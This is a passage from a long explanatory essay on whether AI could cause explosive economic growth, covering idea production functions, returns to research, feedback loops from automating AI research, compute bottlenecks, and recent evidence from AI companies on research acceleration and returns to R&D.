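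He also points out that the data behind the model end between 2017 and 2023, too early to show much effect from recent AI. This is a strong objection to using 1.7% as a forecast. In the freelance test described earlier, the share of assignments that the best AI system fails fell by about 40% in thirteen months. But that test measures what AI can do at a computer, while x measures what companies across the whole economy have handed over. The gap between the two can last a long time. Self-driving cars completed a desert race in 2005, and more than twenty years later most vehicles still have human drivers. McCluskey's case for robots also relies mostly on extending trends in mental work to physical work, where there is much less evidence.

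Other critics question how the model represents innovation. *Why Economists and AI optimists talk past each other* (Coey, 2026) was a reply to the January draft, in which output in 2040 was only 4% higher than it would have been without the acceleration. In the model, each new idea improves machines at all tasks in a fixed pattern. Coey expects inventors to concentrate instead on the bottlenecks, where improvements are most profitable. A separate model, in *Data-Driven Automation* (2026), partly supports this expectation. In it, machines get better at a task as they collect data on it, and when tasks are complements, capital flows towards the tasks with the least data. Automation therefore keeps spreading instead of stalling at the easy tasks. But this result concerns the direction of automation and doesn't show that hard tasks would be automated quickly.

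Coey also suggests counting AI systems as digital workers, whose number can grow through investment. But machines in Jones and Tonetti's model can already replace people completely within a task, and investors can already build more of them. Digital workers would therefore speed up growth only if they could do tasks that other machines can't, which again depends on x.

His suggestion that people and machines might do the weak-link tasks together is a bigger change. Jones and Tonetti assume that better computers never make people better at the tasks they still do. If a nurse with an AI assistant could care for more patients each year, the slowest tasks would improve faster than 0.5% a year, and growth would be higher even if machines never replaced nurses. But this alone would produce explosive growth only if each nurse cared for about 30% more patients every year.

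Coey's remaining objections are that AI could make research itself more productive and that the model does not separately account for AI helping to build better AI. He acknowledges that such extensions are far easier to propose than to build. *Bridging Distant Ideas* (2026) describes a related model by Davidson and others, in which a singularity is possible despite bottlenecks, provided that machines take over tasks fast enough.

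McCluskey attributes nearly all of his disagreement with Jones to the date when capable robots arrive. But in Karger, Kuusela and colleagues' (2026) *Forecasting the Economic Effects of AI*, experts' forecasts differed mainly because of what they thought highly capable AI would do to the economy, and less because of how soon they expected it. To settle the argument, researchers would therefore need to predict AI progress better and also measure which tasks companies hand over to capable AI, how quickly they do it, and how much the remaining work limits their output.

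## When does automated research feed on itself?

Machines that take over human tasks could also take over the research needed to design better machines. The mathematician I. J. Good predicted in 1965 that this would cause an "intelligence explosion", because a machine more capable than any person could design a better one, which could design a better one still. Yudkowsky relied on the same feedback in his exchange with Hanson. But whether self-improvement speeds up or fades depends on how much harder each improvement is than the one before, and neither Good nor Yudkowsky quantified that.

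### What research effort buys

Economists describe research with an idea production function, which gives the growth rate of technology for any amount of research effort:

g = δ × E^λ / A^β

E is research effort, for example the number of researchers. A is the current level of technology, and δ is a constant that sets the scale. The exponent λ measures how much adding research effort at a given time speeds up growth. If λ is 1, twice as many researchers make technology grow twice as fast. λ is usually lower, because people who work in parallel duplicate some of each other's work. The exponent β measures how fast ideas get harder to find. If β is 1, the same researchers produce half the growth rate after technology doubles.

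In Good's story, the machine is the researcher. Suppose that it has a fixed number of computers and that its research effort rises in step with its technology. The growth rate is then proportional to A^(λ − β). If the first doubling of technology takes a year, the later ones take this long:

| λ − β | 2nd doubling | 3rd doubling | 10th doubling |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.5 | 8.5 months | 6 months | 16 days |
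| 0 | 1 year | 1 year | 1 year |
| −0.5 | 17 months | 2 years | 23 years |

When λ − β is 0.5, infinitely many doublings fit into 3.4 years, which is Good's explosion. At −0.5, the machine keeps improving itself forever, but ever more slowly. Good's conclusion therefore requires λ to be greater than β, which self-improvement alone doesn't guarantee. In the passage by Yudkowsky that Hanson criticised in 1998, each doubling took half as long as the one before. That corresponds to a λ of 1 and a β of 0, which means that no work is duplicated and ideas never get harder to find.

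The ratio λ/β, written ν, is the returns to research. Technology grows at a steady rate only if E^λ grows as fast as A^β, so each doubling of research effort then produces ν doublings of technology.

### How much harder do ideas get?

In 1998, Hanson had no data on the number of researchers. Bloom, Jones and colleagues (2017) collected such data for the whole US economy and several industries in *Are Ideas Getting Harder to Find?* US research effort has risen 23-fold since the 1930s, but TFP has not grown any faster, so growth per unit of research has fallen by a factor of 41. The US has to double its research effort every 13 years to keep growth constant.

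The number of researchers needed to double the density of transistors on a chip is more than 18 times what it was in the early 1970s. Research productivity has fallen faster in chips than in the whole economy, by about 7% a year against 5%. Yet chips have by far the best returns in the study, because their density grew by 35% a year while TFP grew by only about 1.5%. Research on chips got harder quickly because so many people were doing it and they got so far. Bloom and colleagues calculate β by dividing the yearly fall in research productivity by the yearly growth in technology, with λ set to 1:

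| What researchers improved | β | ν |
|---|---|---|
| Corn yields | 4.5 to 7.2 | 0.14 to 0.22 |
| Whole US economy | 3.4 | 0.3 |
| Sales of listed companies that do research | 1.1 | 0.9 |
| Density of transistors on chips | 0.2 | 5 |

Economists usually round the figure for the whole economy to 1/3. At that rate, research effort must grow eightfold for technology to double. In chips, doubling research effort brings a 32-fold improvement.

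As Trammell and Korinek point out, we can estimate only the ratio of λ to β from the data, so both could be high or both could be low. We can use the ratio to judge whether a feedback loop can sustain itself, but not how soon it would have any effect. The value of 5 also rests on the assumption that progress in other industries contributed nothing to improvements in chips.

### Machines in research but not in production

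Suppose machines do all research, while making goods still requires people. Companies pay for the machines out of output, so higher output pays for more research. In Trammell and Korinek's model, output rises in proportion to technology. If research effort doubles once and ν is 1/3, technology and output rise by a third of a doubling, or 26%. That pays for a third of a doubling more research, which raises technology and output by another ninth of a doubling, and so on. Research effort levels off after rising by 1.5 doublings in total, including the first.

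The loop therefore magnifies growth from other sources but can't sustain it alone. In the long run, the growth rate of technology rises from a third of the population growth rate to half of it. If population grows by 1% a year, technology grows by 0.5% a year instead of 0.33%. So automating research alone probably wouldn't cause lasting explosive growth if returns stay at the economy-wide estimate.

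There could still be a burst of explosive growth for as long as the number of AI chips keeps multiplying. If AI software were as efficient as the brain, the Nvidia chips in existence in early 2026 could run about 10 million virtual researchers, roughly the number of human researchers in the world. That stock of chips has doubled about every ten months for six years. If research effort kept growing at the same pace, technology would approach one doubling every 30 months, or 32% growth a year, even with ν at 1/3. Spending on information-processing equipment is less than 2% of US GDP, so it has room to rise. But people would still have to build the chips, and the calculation assumes that research requires only thinking.

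A burst could also last longer than this reasoning implies, because the extra research might produce the machines that automate production.

### Why machines might get better returns

The estimate of 1/3 for ν comes from human researchers, and machines might do better. The average ability of researchers fell as research employed more of the population, according to work by Ekerdt and Wu cited by Trammell and Korinek. Without that decline, ν would have been about 3/5. AI companies can avoid such a decline by running more copies of their best model.

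People also exchange thoughts slowly, through speech and writing. A larger research budget can pay for more people, but it can't give them larger brains. It can pay for a larger AI system, though, which might raise λ. Such a system could also consider combinations of ideas too large for one person to hold in mind, which might lower β.

Even a moderate improvement would matter if production were partly automated too. When machines do all research and production follows the bakery equation, growth accelerates towards a singularity if ν is greater than the labour share. The previous example required ν above 1, but the requirement is weaker here because extra capital adds to output without extra workers. If ν is 1/3, the capital share would have to rise from about a third of income to more than two thirds, whereas if ν is 3/5, it would only have to pass 40%.

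Other considerations count against explosive growth. Some experiments must wait for the results of earlier ones, so there may be a maximum growth rate that adding researchers cannot raise. Researchers also learn from what happens when people use a technology, and even brilliant automated researchers would eventually run short of such information unless the rest of the economy grew too. In some models, companies also invest less in new products if rivals will soon replace those products.

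### Adding up the loops

AI runs on chips and software, two fields with better returns than the economy as a whole. Davidson, Halperin and colleagues (2026), in *When Does Automating AI Research Produce Explosive Growth?*, combine them with everything else in one model. It contains a technological loop, in which better chips and software provide more AI researchers, who improve chips and software further. It also contains an economic loop, in which research raises output and the extra output pays for more research. Growth keeps accelerating if

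f_Y + f_S × ν_S + f_H × ν_H + f_A × ν_A / (labour share) > 1

Each f is an automated share, the fraction of tasks that machines perform. The letters stand for the production of goods and services (Y), software research (S), hardware research (H) and general research (A).

To see where the terms come from, suppose that AI labour, the total amount of work AI systems can do, rises by 1%. AI labour depends on how many chips there are, how good they are and how efficiently software uses them.

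- Software research gets f_S% more effort, which makes software f_S × ν_S% more efficient.
- Hardware research gets f_H% more effort, which makes chips f_H × ν_H% better.
- General research raises TFP by f_A × ν_A%. Output eventually rises by more than that, because people turn part of the extra output into capital. Dividing by the labour share accounts for this.
- AI workers in production raise output by f_Y%, once other capital has caught up.

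The extra output buys more chips, so all these gains increase AI labour. If they add up to more than 1%, each round of the loop is larger than the last.

Davidson and colleagues set ν_S to 1 and ν_H to 5. For general research they use a β of 3.1, from the 2020 published version of Bloom and colleagues' paper, which makes ν_A about 0.32. Dividing ν_A by a labour share of about 0.6 gives f_A a weight of 0.53.

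| What machines do | Left side of the condition |
|---|---|
| All general research, nothing else | 0.53 |
| All software research, nothing else | 1.00 |
| 20% of hardware research, nothing else | 1.00 |
| 13.3% of the tasks in all four areas | 1.00 |
| All software research and 5% of the tasks elsewhere | 1.33 |

Automating all general research would fall well short, which agrees with Trammell and Korinek. But automating slightly more than 13% of every kind of work would be enough, as would automating slightly more than a fifth of hardware research.

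Two thirds of the total for uniform automation comes from hardware, so the 13% depends heavily on setting ν_H at 5. Davidson, Hadshar and MacAskill (2025) start from the same figure in a rough research note, *Once AI Research is Automated, Will AI Progress Accelerate?* Human thinking may be only 60% of what goes into hardware research, which would lower ν_H to 3. Better chips also let companies train more capable models, which might double it to 6. Davidson and his coauthors settle on about 4 because the easiest improvements are gone, and say the true value may be lower because chips are approaching physical limits. The threshold for uniform automation is 15% if ν_H is 4, and would be 28% if it were only 1.

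There is reason to doubt thresholds this low. Computers took over much of the drawing and checking in chip design decades ago, and machines did 81% of the tasks in US private business by 2023, according to estimates Jones and Tonetti obtained from ChatGPT. Yet growth hasn't exploded. The comparison is imperfect because those older machines, unlike AI workers, didn't grow in number with every improvement in software. But the condition also assumes that σ between tasks is 1. If tasks are complements, the automated ones matter less as they get cheaper, so simply counting them overstates how strong the loop is.

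### A singularity in six years?

Davidson and colleagues simulate the case in the last row of the table, where AI does all software research and 5% of the tasks everywhere else. Their model reaches a singularity within six years.

The date is so early partly because chips and software already improve much faster than the economy grows. In the hyperbolic equation with ε at 0.33, growth that starts at 50% a year reaches infinity after six years, while growth that starts at 3% takes a century. (This is only an illustration, since the simulation has several growth rates that change separately.)

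Davidson and colleagues acknowledge several weaknesses. The baseline has no bottlenecks. Its two investment rates are 41% and 25% of output, which would leave only about a third for consumption if both came out of the same output. The estimate of returns to software research comes from chess engines and may not apply well to research on general AI.

The result depends most on the software figure, ν_S. When AI does all software research and ν_S is exactly 1, the software loop barely sustains itself, and any automation elsewhere raises the total above 1. If ν_S is 0.8, the total in the simulated case falls to 1.13, which is still enough to sustain the acceleration. If ν_S is 0.5, the total is 0.83 and the acceleration fades, unless AI does about 8% of the tasks elsewhere instead of 5%.

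Published estimates cover this whole range. Davidson, Hadshar and MacAskill report returns of 0.8 for chess, 1.1 for linear programming (a method of planning the best use of limited resources) and 1.4 for image recognition. For AI software in general, they cite an estimate of 1.2, with a range from 0.4 to 3.6. They put the chance that each loop would accelerate by itself at about 50% for software, 65% for chip design and 80% for robots building chips. These odds leave out regulation and other human obstacles.

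World output would also be slow to respond. If AI does 5% of the tasks in production, ten times as much AI labour raises output by only about 12%. For AI labour alone to lift world growth from 3% to 30%, it would have to increase about a hundredfold in a single year. General research would add some growth, but GDP growth might still rise very little for most of the six years.

### Bottlenecks inside research

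The weak links that hold back production exist in research too. A drug company needs ideas for molecules, but it also needs cell cultures, animal tests and trials on patients. In *Artificial Intelligence in Research and Development*, Benjamin Jones (2025) worked out how much faster a field would progress, for the same research budget, if AI became extremely good at some of the field's tasks.

His main example sets σ between research tasks at 0.5. Machines of all kinds, from microscopes to computers, do half of the tasks and account for a third of spending. If they became infinitely good at those tasks, the budget would move to the human tasks that remain, and progress would speed up by a factor of (1 / (1 − 1/3))², or 2.25. This is the formula from the previous section for the case where freed resources can move. The other rows follow in the same way:

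| Tasks that machines do infinitely well | Research speeds up by a factor of |
|---|---|
| Half of what machines do today | 1.44 |
| Everything machines do today | 2.25 |
| The same, plus 25% of today's human tasks | 4 |
| The same, plus 50% of today's human tasks | 9 |
| The same, plus 90% of today's human tasks | 225 |

For research to become ten times as fast, AI would have to take over slightly more than half of what human researchers now do, however good it was at other research tasks. The more it took over beyond that point, the less productive machines would need to be. If AI took over 60% of the human tasks, machines would need to be about 100 times as productive as today's, and at 80%, about 10 times as productive.

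Jones takes his σ of 0.5 from a study of hundreds of scientific and technical fields. The study compared research teams with different members, so it measured how well one person can replace another, which may differ from how well a machine can replace a person. His examples point the same way. A computer can now take a minute to invert a matrix that would take him a lifetime by hand, but economics has not advanced nearly that fast. AlphaFold, an AI system that predicts protein shapes, solved a famous problem but did not make drug development as a whole much faster.

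Jones accepts that AI could enormously speed up pure mathematics and software design, because they consist almost entirely of thinking. He expects a much smaller speedup in particle physics or drug development. Since the economy needs progress in many fields, the slow ones would hold back overall progress a second time, which he calls a "double bottleneck".

This is a strong argument against expecting explosive growth from brilliant AI that does only a minority of research tasks. It is weaker against the feedback loop, because Jones calculates a single speed-up and doesn't let the faster research produce better AI. Without that feedback, even a tenfold speed-up raises the level of technology but not its long-run growth rate. With β at 3.1, technology eventually becomes about 2.1 times as advanced as it would have been otherwise. If faster research does improve AI, the outcome depends on whether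 AI keeps taking over the remaining tasks.

### Can automation stay ahead of the bottlenecks?

In a later section of their paper, Davidson and colleagues let tasks be complements. Automating a fixed share of tasks then can't sustain the acceleration, because the remaining human tasks set a ceiling on research however good the machines get. But the ceiling rises whenever AI takes over more of those tasks. With σ at 0.5, halving the share of tasks left to humans makes the ceiling four times as high. They find that growth can still explode if automation advances fast enough to raise the ceiling faster than ideas get harder to find.

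In *Efficiency vs Capability in the Intelligence Explosion* (October 2026), Karthik Tadepalli tries to measure whether automation is that fast in AI research. He considers an explosion in software alone, with the number of chips and human researchers fixed, and separates two kinds of progress. Capability is the share of research tasks that AI can do, and efficiency is how much of that work it does with a given amount of computing.

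An explosion needs both. If only efficiency improves, the human tasks become the bottleneck. If only capability improves, the same computers have to spread their work over more and more tasks, and the total supply of AI labour doesn't grow. Tadepalli therefore defines returns for each, which have to be above 1:

efficiency returns = growth of efficiency / growth of research effort

capability returns = rate at which the human share shrinks / ((1 − σ) × growth of research effort)

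On his central figures, AI becomes about 2.5 times as efficient each year, while the number of researchers at the leading companies grows about 2.4-fold. As continuous growth rates, these are 0.92 and 0.86. Dividing the first by the second gives efficiency returns of 1.07, barely enough for automated research to feed on itself. The plausible range for these returns is 0.45 to 2.52.

No one has a complete list of the tasks in AI research, so Tadepalli estimates capability indirectly. The nonprofit METR measures software tasks by how many hours they take a skilled person, and tracks the length at which AI succeeds half the time. Since 2023 that length has doubled about every 131 days. From the mix of long and short tasks in METR's tests, Tadepalli calculates that each doubling lets AI do about 60% of the remaining human work. He attributes a little under half of the progress to better software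 and the rest to more computing power. If σ is 0.61, he estimates capability returns at 3.45, with a range of 0.60 to 8.22.

When Tadepalli drew values at random from the ranges for all his inputs, both returns were above 1 in 49% of draws. He warns that this is not the probability of an explosion, because the ranges only reflect the spread of published evidence.

The capability figure looks too high. If AI takes over 60% of the remaining work every 131 days, people will do only 8% of that work after one year and less than 0.1% after three. Yet in the same calculation, AI companies more than double their research staff every year. METR's tasks are self-contained and have checkable results, unlike much of a researcher's job. The conclusion may still hold, because capability returns would be above 1 even if the human share shrank at only a third of the estimated rate.

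The model also leaves out the computing that AI companies use for experiments, which Tadepalli calls one of the largest potential bottlenecks. Automated researchers that had to wait for computers would contribute less than the model assumes. But the model may understate AI's effect in other ways. AI never does all the research in it, and an AI with much better judgement than any person about what to investigate counts only as a gain in efficiency.

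Efficiency returns were lower than capability returns in 80% of the draws, so efficiency is more likely to be the obstacle. Researchers also know the least about it. The four estimates of efficiency growth that Tadepalli combines range from 9% to more than 200% a year. Learning the true rate would remove 45% of the uncertainty about whether an explosion occurs in his model, compared with 24% for learning all the other inputs together.

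## How strong is the feedback in AI research today?

Tadepalli had to rely on public estimates because AI companies hold the most important figures. Some companies released more of these figures in the autumn of 2026. *The Economics of Recursive Self-Improvement* (Cunningham, Althoff and colleagues, 2026) shows how to use such figures to judge how strong the feedback is. The paper's rough calculation is that the feedback is a little over half as strong as it would need to be for AI research to keep speeding up by itself.

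### How the loops combine

Cunningham and colleagues ask under what conditions AI progress would keep accelerating without additional human researchers or chips, which they call self-sustaining acceleration. They measure progress by algorithmic efficiency, which rises as the computing power needed to train a model of a given ability falls. Between 2019 and 2026, better algorithms cut the time needed to train a model to the level of OpenAI's GPT-2 by a factor of 700.

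The total elasticity measures the strength of the feedback. It is the percentage by which the yearly improvement in algorithmic efficiency changes when efficiency rises by 1%. If it is exactly 1, the yearly improvement grows in proportion to efficiency, so efficiency rises at a constant percentage rate. Above 1 that rate keeps rising, and below 1 it falls. The excess over 1 plays the same role as ε in the hyperbolic equation.

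Efficiency affects later discoveries in more than one way. Suppose that 1% more efficient algorithms make models 2% more capable, and that 1% more capable models speed up discovery by 0.4%. Elasticities multiply along a loop, so this loop has a strength of 2 × 0.4 = 0.8. Past discoveries also directly make new ones easier or harder to find, and we add that effect to the loop. An effect of 0.3 brings the total to 1.1, so progress accelerates, while an effect of 0.1 brings it to 0.9, so progress slows down.

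Cunningham and colleagues also derive a condition that includes the economic loop, but they leave that loop out of their estimate because it works more slowly.

### Where the 15% and the 9% come from

For the estimate, they rearrange the condition so that three numbers multiplied together must exceed 1:

return to research × research gain per unit of capability × capability gain from efficiency > 1

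They set the return to research (ν in the previous section) to 1, because algorithmic efficiency and research inputs both seem to have tripled every year.

They measure capability on the Epoch Capabilities Index, which combines many benchmarks into one scale. Across past models, each doubling of training computing power came with a gain of about 4.5 points, and they assume that doubling efficiency adds the same amount. Converted to the formula's units, this gain gives 6.5 for the third number.

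The middle number must therefore be above 1/6.5, or about 15% per point. A doubling of efficiency adds 4.5 points, and those points have to double research effort to produce the next doubling. Claude Opus 4.8 scores one point more than Claude Opus 4.7, so switching from 4.7 to 4.8 would have to make all of Anthropic's research about 15% more productive.

Cunningham and colleagues estimate the actual gain starting from February 2025, when Anthropic released Claude 3.7 Sonnet together with its coding agent, Claude Code. Studies at the time found no clear benefit to engineers. Opus 4.8 scores 16 points higher than Claude 3.7 Sonnet, and Anthropic's staff reported in 2026 that Claude made them four times as productive. A fourfold gain over 16 points is about 9% a point, compounded. To reach the threshold, the same 16 points would have had to make research almost twelve times as productive.

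Both figures are fragile. The 15% depends on how fast algorithms improve, and published estimates differ widely. The table shows what the threshold becomes under each estimate that the paper cites, if research inputs still triple every year. (Pretraining is the first stage of training, in which a model learns to predict text.)

| Yearly growth in algorithmic efficiency | What the estimate covers | Research gain needed per point | Strength of the loop if the gain is 9% |
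|---|---|---|---|
| 1.5 times | Pretraining of small models | 42% | 0.21 |
| 2.5 times | Pretraining of the largest models | 18% | 0.47 |
| 3 times | Pretraining (the value used) | 15% | 0.56 |
| 3.5 times | All of model development | 13% | 0.64 |
| 10 times | All of model development | 7% | 1.18 |

The last row gives the opposite result. But research inputs may also have grown faster than threefold, which would raise the threshold again. OpenAI said in July 2026 that the share of its research computing power used to run coding agents had grown 100-fold in six months.

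The 9% is probably too high as an average, because people tend to overestimate how much AI helps them. Technical workers in a METR survey reported gains of 1.4 to 2 times, equivalent to only 2% to 4% per point. The staff estimates also cover only engineers' own tasks, while research also needs experiments. On the other hand, an average over 16 points doesn't show any recent rise. Cunningham and colleagues think the gain per point is growing, since moving from GPT-4 to GPT-5 helped researchers far more than moving from GPT-1 to GPT-2.

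The futurist Ramez Naam sees a much wider gap. He estimates in *Where's the "intelligence explosion"?* that the loop would have to be 5 to 10 times stronger to sustain itself.

### Can better researchers make up for scarce chips?

Tadepalli's model left out the chips that AI researchers need for experiments. If a thousand extra researchers had to share the same chips, they might achieve very little, or they might choose their experiments so carefully that they needed to run fewer.

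Whitfill and Wu (2025), in *Will Compute Bottlenecks Prevent an Intelligence Explosion?*, tried to find out which is right by estimating σ between computing power and research labour. They consider AI that can fully replace human researchers while the number of chips stays fixed. If σ is above 1, progress explodes when λ is greater than β, as in Good's story. If σ is below 1, progress explodes only if ideas get easier to find over time, in which case human researchers could have caused an explosion without AI. Whitfill and Wu find that implausible, so whether AI causes an explosion depends almost entirely on σ.

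They collected data on OpenAI, DeepMind, Anthropic and the Chinese company DeepSeek for various years between 2014 and 2024, 27 yearly observations in all. They then looked at how each firm changed its mix of chips and people when one became cheaper relative to the other. Computing power became much cheaper compared with researchers' pay, and firms used far more of it per employee. They estimated σ at 2.58, which makes computing power and researchers strong substitutes.

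Whitfill and Wu then repeated the estimate, counting how many experiments nearly as large as the biggest models a firm could afford, because improving those models may require experiments of that size. Models grew so quickly that each such experiment became more expensive relative to researchers' pay, yet firms spent a growing share of their money on them, as buyers do with complements. The new estimate of σ was −0.10, which is impossible in theory but not statistically different from zero. A σ of zero would mean that extra researchers achieve nothing without extra experiments.

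We can't tell from the data which version is right. Firms don't publish how much computing power they use for research, so Whitfill and Wu assumed that it was a third of what went into training, in every firm and every year. They based this on a news report about OpenAI's spending in 2024. Epoch AI later estimated that experiments took 90% of OpenAI's research computing power that year and final training runs 10%. Using the wrong ratio wouldn't distort the result if the true ratio was constant, but it would if the true ratio changed over time. The distortion would be greatest in the second version, which in effect assumes that the number of large experiments never changed.

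Whitfill and Wu also helped write the September 2026 paper, which calls their earlier findings inconclusive and gives no new estimate of σ.

### Choosing experiments

*TasteVal* (Jaffe and Sherburn, 2026) now provides better evidence on whether good judgement can save computing power. Jaffe and Sherburn gave AI models and human experts the same eight research problems, such as choosing training data for a language model. Each model or expert decided which experiments to run and what to conclude from them, while the same separate AI agent wrote the code for everyone. Each attempt could use one chip for 40 hours. They recruited 24 experts, at least two for each problem, and compared the models with the best human attempt.

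Claude Opus 5.5 needed 2.3 times less computing time than the best expert to reach the same result, with a 95% confidence interval from 1.15 to 4.37. An attempt by the model cost $282 on average, compared with $9,123 for an expert. AI's advantage in computing time has doubled about every three months since December 2025, after doubling every 14 months before that. But models' performance, measured by the quality of the result after the full 40 hours, has doubled about every 15 months since 2023, with no sign of acceleration.

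The test doesn't include choosing which problem to work on. Every problem also came with a fast, clear score, which frontier research often lacks. When Jaffe and Sherburn hid the scoring method on four of the problems, two models' efficiency fell by half or slightly more, though with so few problems this could be chance. They also checked 540 of the models' solutions and found no components that were new to the literature. The human experts didn't invent any either, so this is better evidence about the test than about how people and AI differ.

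Jaffe and Sherburn also applied their result to the 15% threshold. On their trend, each index point makes experiments 15.1% more productive. A point also makes AI researchers themselves more valuable, by as much as running 15% to 30% more copies of them, on the estimates Cunningham and colleagues use. The total gain per point is then

0.151 × share of spending on experiments + γ × share of spending on AI researchers

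where γ is between 0.15 and 0.3. Suppose that γ is 0.25. If a lab spends half its money on experiments and half on AI researchers, the gain is 20% a point, which is above the threshold. If it spends a third on each of these and a third on human researchers, the gain is 13%, which is below it. So even this trend produces self-sustaining acceleration only if AI replaces nearly all of the human researchers, and only if skill on small, tidy problems carries over to the largest experiments.

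### Inside the companies

OpenAI's researchers give their agents a much wider range of work. According to OpenAI's *Research acceleration* update of November 2026, in October agents completed 46% of the tasks that would take a person two to four hours without help, up from 23% in March. For tasks of four to eight hours, the figure rose from 13% to 35%. Agents succeeded 79% of the time at monitoring training runs, 35% at launching them and 25% at writing the code that runs finished models.

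These percentages cover only the tasks that researchers chose to delegate. Researchers may have learned which tasks suit the agents, which would raise the success rate even if the agents didn't improve. They may also have handed over harder work, which would hide some improvement. The first edition, OpenAI's *Research acceleration* (2026), reports that people stepped in at least once in over half of the successful four-to-eight-hour tasks. High-level planning made up a tiny part of the agents' work. Naam, in *The Most Important Charts in AI are Wrong*, calculates from OpenAI's data that agents reach 80% reliability only on tasks of about 16 minutes.

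Agents can also complete many more tasks without speeding up progress to the same degree. In October the typical OpenAI researcher ran 5.7 working days' worth of agent work every day, 11 times as much as in May, according to Infobae's *OpenAI reveló que sus agentes de inteligencia artificial ya completan casi la mitad de las tareas* (2026). TechRadar's *AI agents ace 79% of training-run checks* reports that OpenAI's models have gained 16.4 points a year on the company's internal index since August 2025. Epoch AI's index shows a gain of 14 points a year for the whole field since late 2024. The two indexes use different benchmarks, but the pace of progress has clearly not risen anywhere near as much as agent use.

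The ability of OpenAI's models to predict text also improved much faster in 2026. The company attributed this mainly to long-term investment in research and chips, and only partly to automation, according to The Free Press Journal's *OpenAI Calls For Common AI Safety Limits*.

The evidence of acceleration is stronger at Anthropic, which let METR examine its internal data from August to October. METR found that the company's models had improved 1.9 times as fast since October 2025 as before, with a 95% confidence interval from 1.5 to 2.8 (The Indian Express' *How is Anthropic using AI to speed up its own development?*). METR was confident that faster growth in the computing power used for training did not explain the acceleration. It attributed about 80% of the acceleration to AI (Infobae's *Anthropic no ha puesto freno a la IA*, 2026) but called that share very uncertain.

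Outsiders can't check the 80%, because Anthropic removed most of the evidence that METR considered most useful. According to Naam, the economists Alex Imas and Luis Garicano find that faster growth in spending and other inputs seems to explain much of the acceleration. The index also covers tasks that are easy to check, and the years used for comparison may have been unusually slow.

Even if METR is right, a doubled pace isn't yet self-sustaining acceleration. Anthropic kept adding chips throughout, whereas the definition holds the number of chips fixed. Staff using the best internal model said it made them about 12 times as productive. The threshold required a twelvefold gain over 16 points, but Opus 4.8 was already 16 points above Claude 3.7 Sonnet. The newer internal models are presumably higher still, so the average gain per point is still below 15%.

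The latest step is harder to dismiss. Staff reported twice the gain they had reported with Claude Mythos 5 a few months earlier. If that doubling took fewer than 4.5 points of extra capability, the newest models would pass the test. But METR treats these informal polls as very weak evidence, because people answered with little thought and speeding up employees doesn't speed up the whole company by the same amount.

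### Narrow and broad capabilities

Even a self-sustaining loop might have little effect on most of the economy. Cunningham and colleagues distinguish narrow capabilities, which help to improve algorithms, from broad ones, which raise economic output. Only the narrow ones feed the loop. An AI system could become very good at speeding up training runs, where a computer can verify the improvement in minutes, without getting much better at nursing or running a building site.

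Broad capabilities will accelerate too only if algorithmic progress keeps carrying over to them. Suppose the total elasticity is 1.2, so algorithms improve faster and faster. If each 1% rise in efficiency also weakens the link to broad capabilities by 0.3%, the relevant total is 1.2 − 0.3 = 0.9, and broad capabilities don't accelerate. The link could weaken if AI needed data from hospitals or building sites that better algorithms can't supply.

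Rapid progress in AI research does not by itself meet Hanson's condition, which requires a high return even on the marginal project. It raises the return on AI research, but it raises returns elsewhere only if the resulting models do work that other industries need. Cunningham and colleagues cite a 2026 survey of more than 5,000 executives that found little sign of this. Nine out of ten reported that AI had no effect on their firm's productivity or employment over the previous three years. A narrow system might still discover something with broad uses, such as a way to learn a new job from very few examples. The difference between returns in AI research and returns elsewhere therefore makes a delay likely, but it doesn't rule out a broad acceleration later.

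The narrow loop could also run out of improvements. If AI improves only some of the algorithms that training depends on, the others will limit overall progress. Some algorithms also have a ceiling. For example, code that already uses half of a chip's capacity can at most become twice as fast. When METR let agents spend more and more money on speeding up the training of a small language model, the agents found cheap improvements at first but nearly stopped making progress after a few thousand dollars per attempt. Spending on human researchers kept producing improvements for longer. Cunningham and colleagues therefore expect growth spurts, in which the total elasticity may exceed 1 for a while and then fall.

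### What companies could publish

Most of the uncertainty comes from figures that AI companies have or could collect. The September paper lists what its authors would like to see:

| What companies could publish or test | What it would pin down |
|---|---|
| Computing power used to train each model since 2024 | Growth in algorithmic efficiency, half of the return to research |
| Research staff by role and seniority | Growth in human research effort, part of the other half |
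| Spending on experiments, by field and year | How fast experiments grow, and how much they limit research |
| Spending on running AI for research | Growth in AI research effort, and the weight of AI in the research gain per point |
| Total research spending, with an index of input prices | A second estimate of growth in research effort |
| Trials that randomly give staff more capable models | The research gain per point |
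| Results of AI working alone on real training problems | The research gain per point, without human help |
| Up-to-date tests of better models against more copies | γ, the value of capability compared with numbers |
| Trials that randomly give teams more staff or more chips | σ between researchers and computing power |
| Algorithmic efficiency at several model sizes | Whether better algorithms raise capability as much as more chips do |
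| AI use by task, linked to firms' output | How far capability raises output across the economy |
| Revenue, and how financing costs respond to better models | The loop from capability to money to more chips |

Data on spending to run AI for research would be especially useful, because this spending enters two of the three numbers in the condition and the paper found no data on it. OpenAI has since disclosed that its median researcher uses $2,400 of AI a day at list prices. Outsiders cannot convert this to a share of spending without matching figures for salaries and experiments.

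Randomised trials with staff and chips would be expensive. Cunningham and colleagues suggest the cheaper option of asking research managers how much faster they would progress with twice the staff, twice the chips, or both. OpenAI's November survey asked researchers a similar question: what they would give up to keep their best coding agents for three months. The median answers were 40% of their team's staff or 30% of its computing power. These answers show how much researchers value the agents, but not whether more agents would still help if the number of chips stayed the same.

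## Would investors pay for the expansion?

Companies will pay for research only if enough of the benefit comes back to them, however productive the research becomes. In Hanson's model, how much comes back depends on the captured share, i, which he guessed was 50%. Economists have since produced better estimates, at least for research and development (R&D).

### How much do innovators keep?

In 2004 the economist William Nordhaus estimated that American innovators had kept about 2% of the value of their innovations since 1948. Customers got nearly all the rest through lower prices. But he counted only profits above an ordinary return on the money invested. Hanson's captured share, i, includes that ordinary return, so 2% is too low for it.

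*A Calculation of the Social Returns to Innovation* (Jones and Summers, 2022) calculates the return on R&D to society as a whole. If the United States stopped all R&D for one year and then resumed the same projects, it would save 2.7% of GDP once. But every later improvement would arrive a year late, leaving people 1.8% poorer in each following year. Dividing 1.8 by 2.7 gives a total return of 67% a year.

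This method includes failed projects and cancels out the profits that companies take from each other. But it assumes that R&D causes all growth in income per person, and does so immediately. If the benefits take ten years to arrive, the return falls to 16%. If the cost includes all the extra capital that growth requires, the return is 20%. After such corrections, Jones and Summers consider $5 of benefit per dollar of R&D a conservative estimate.

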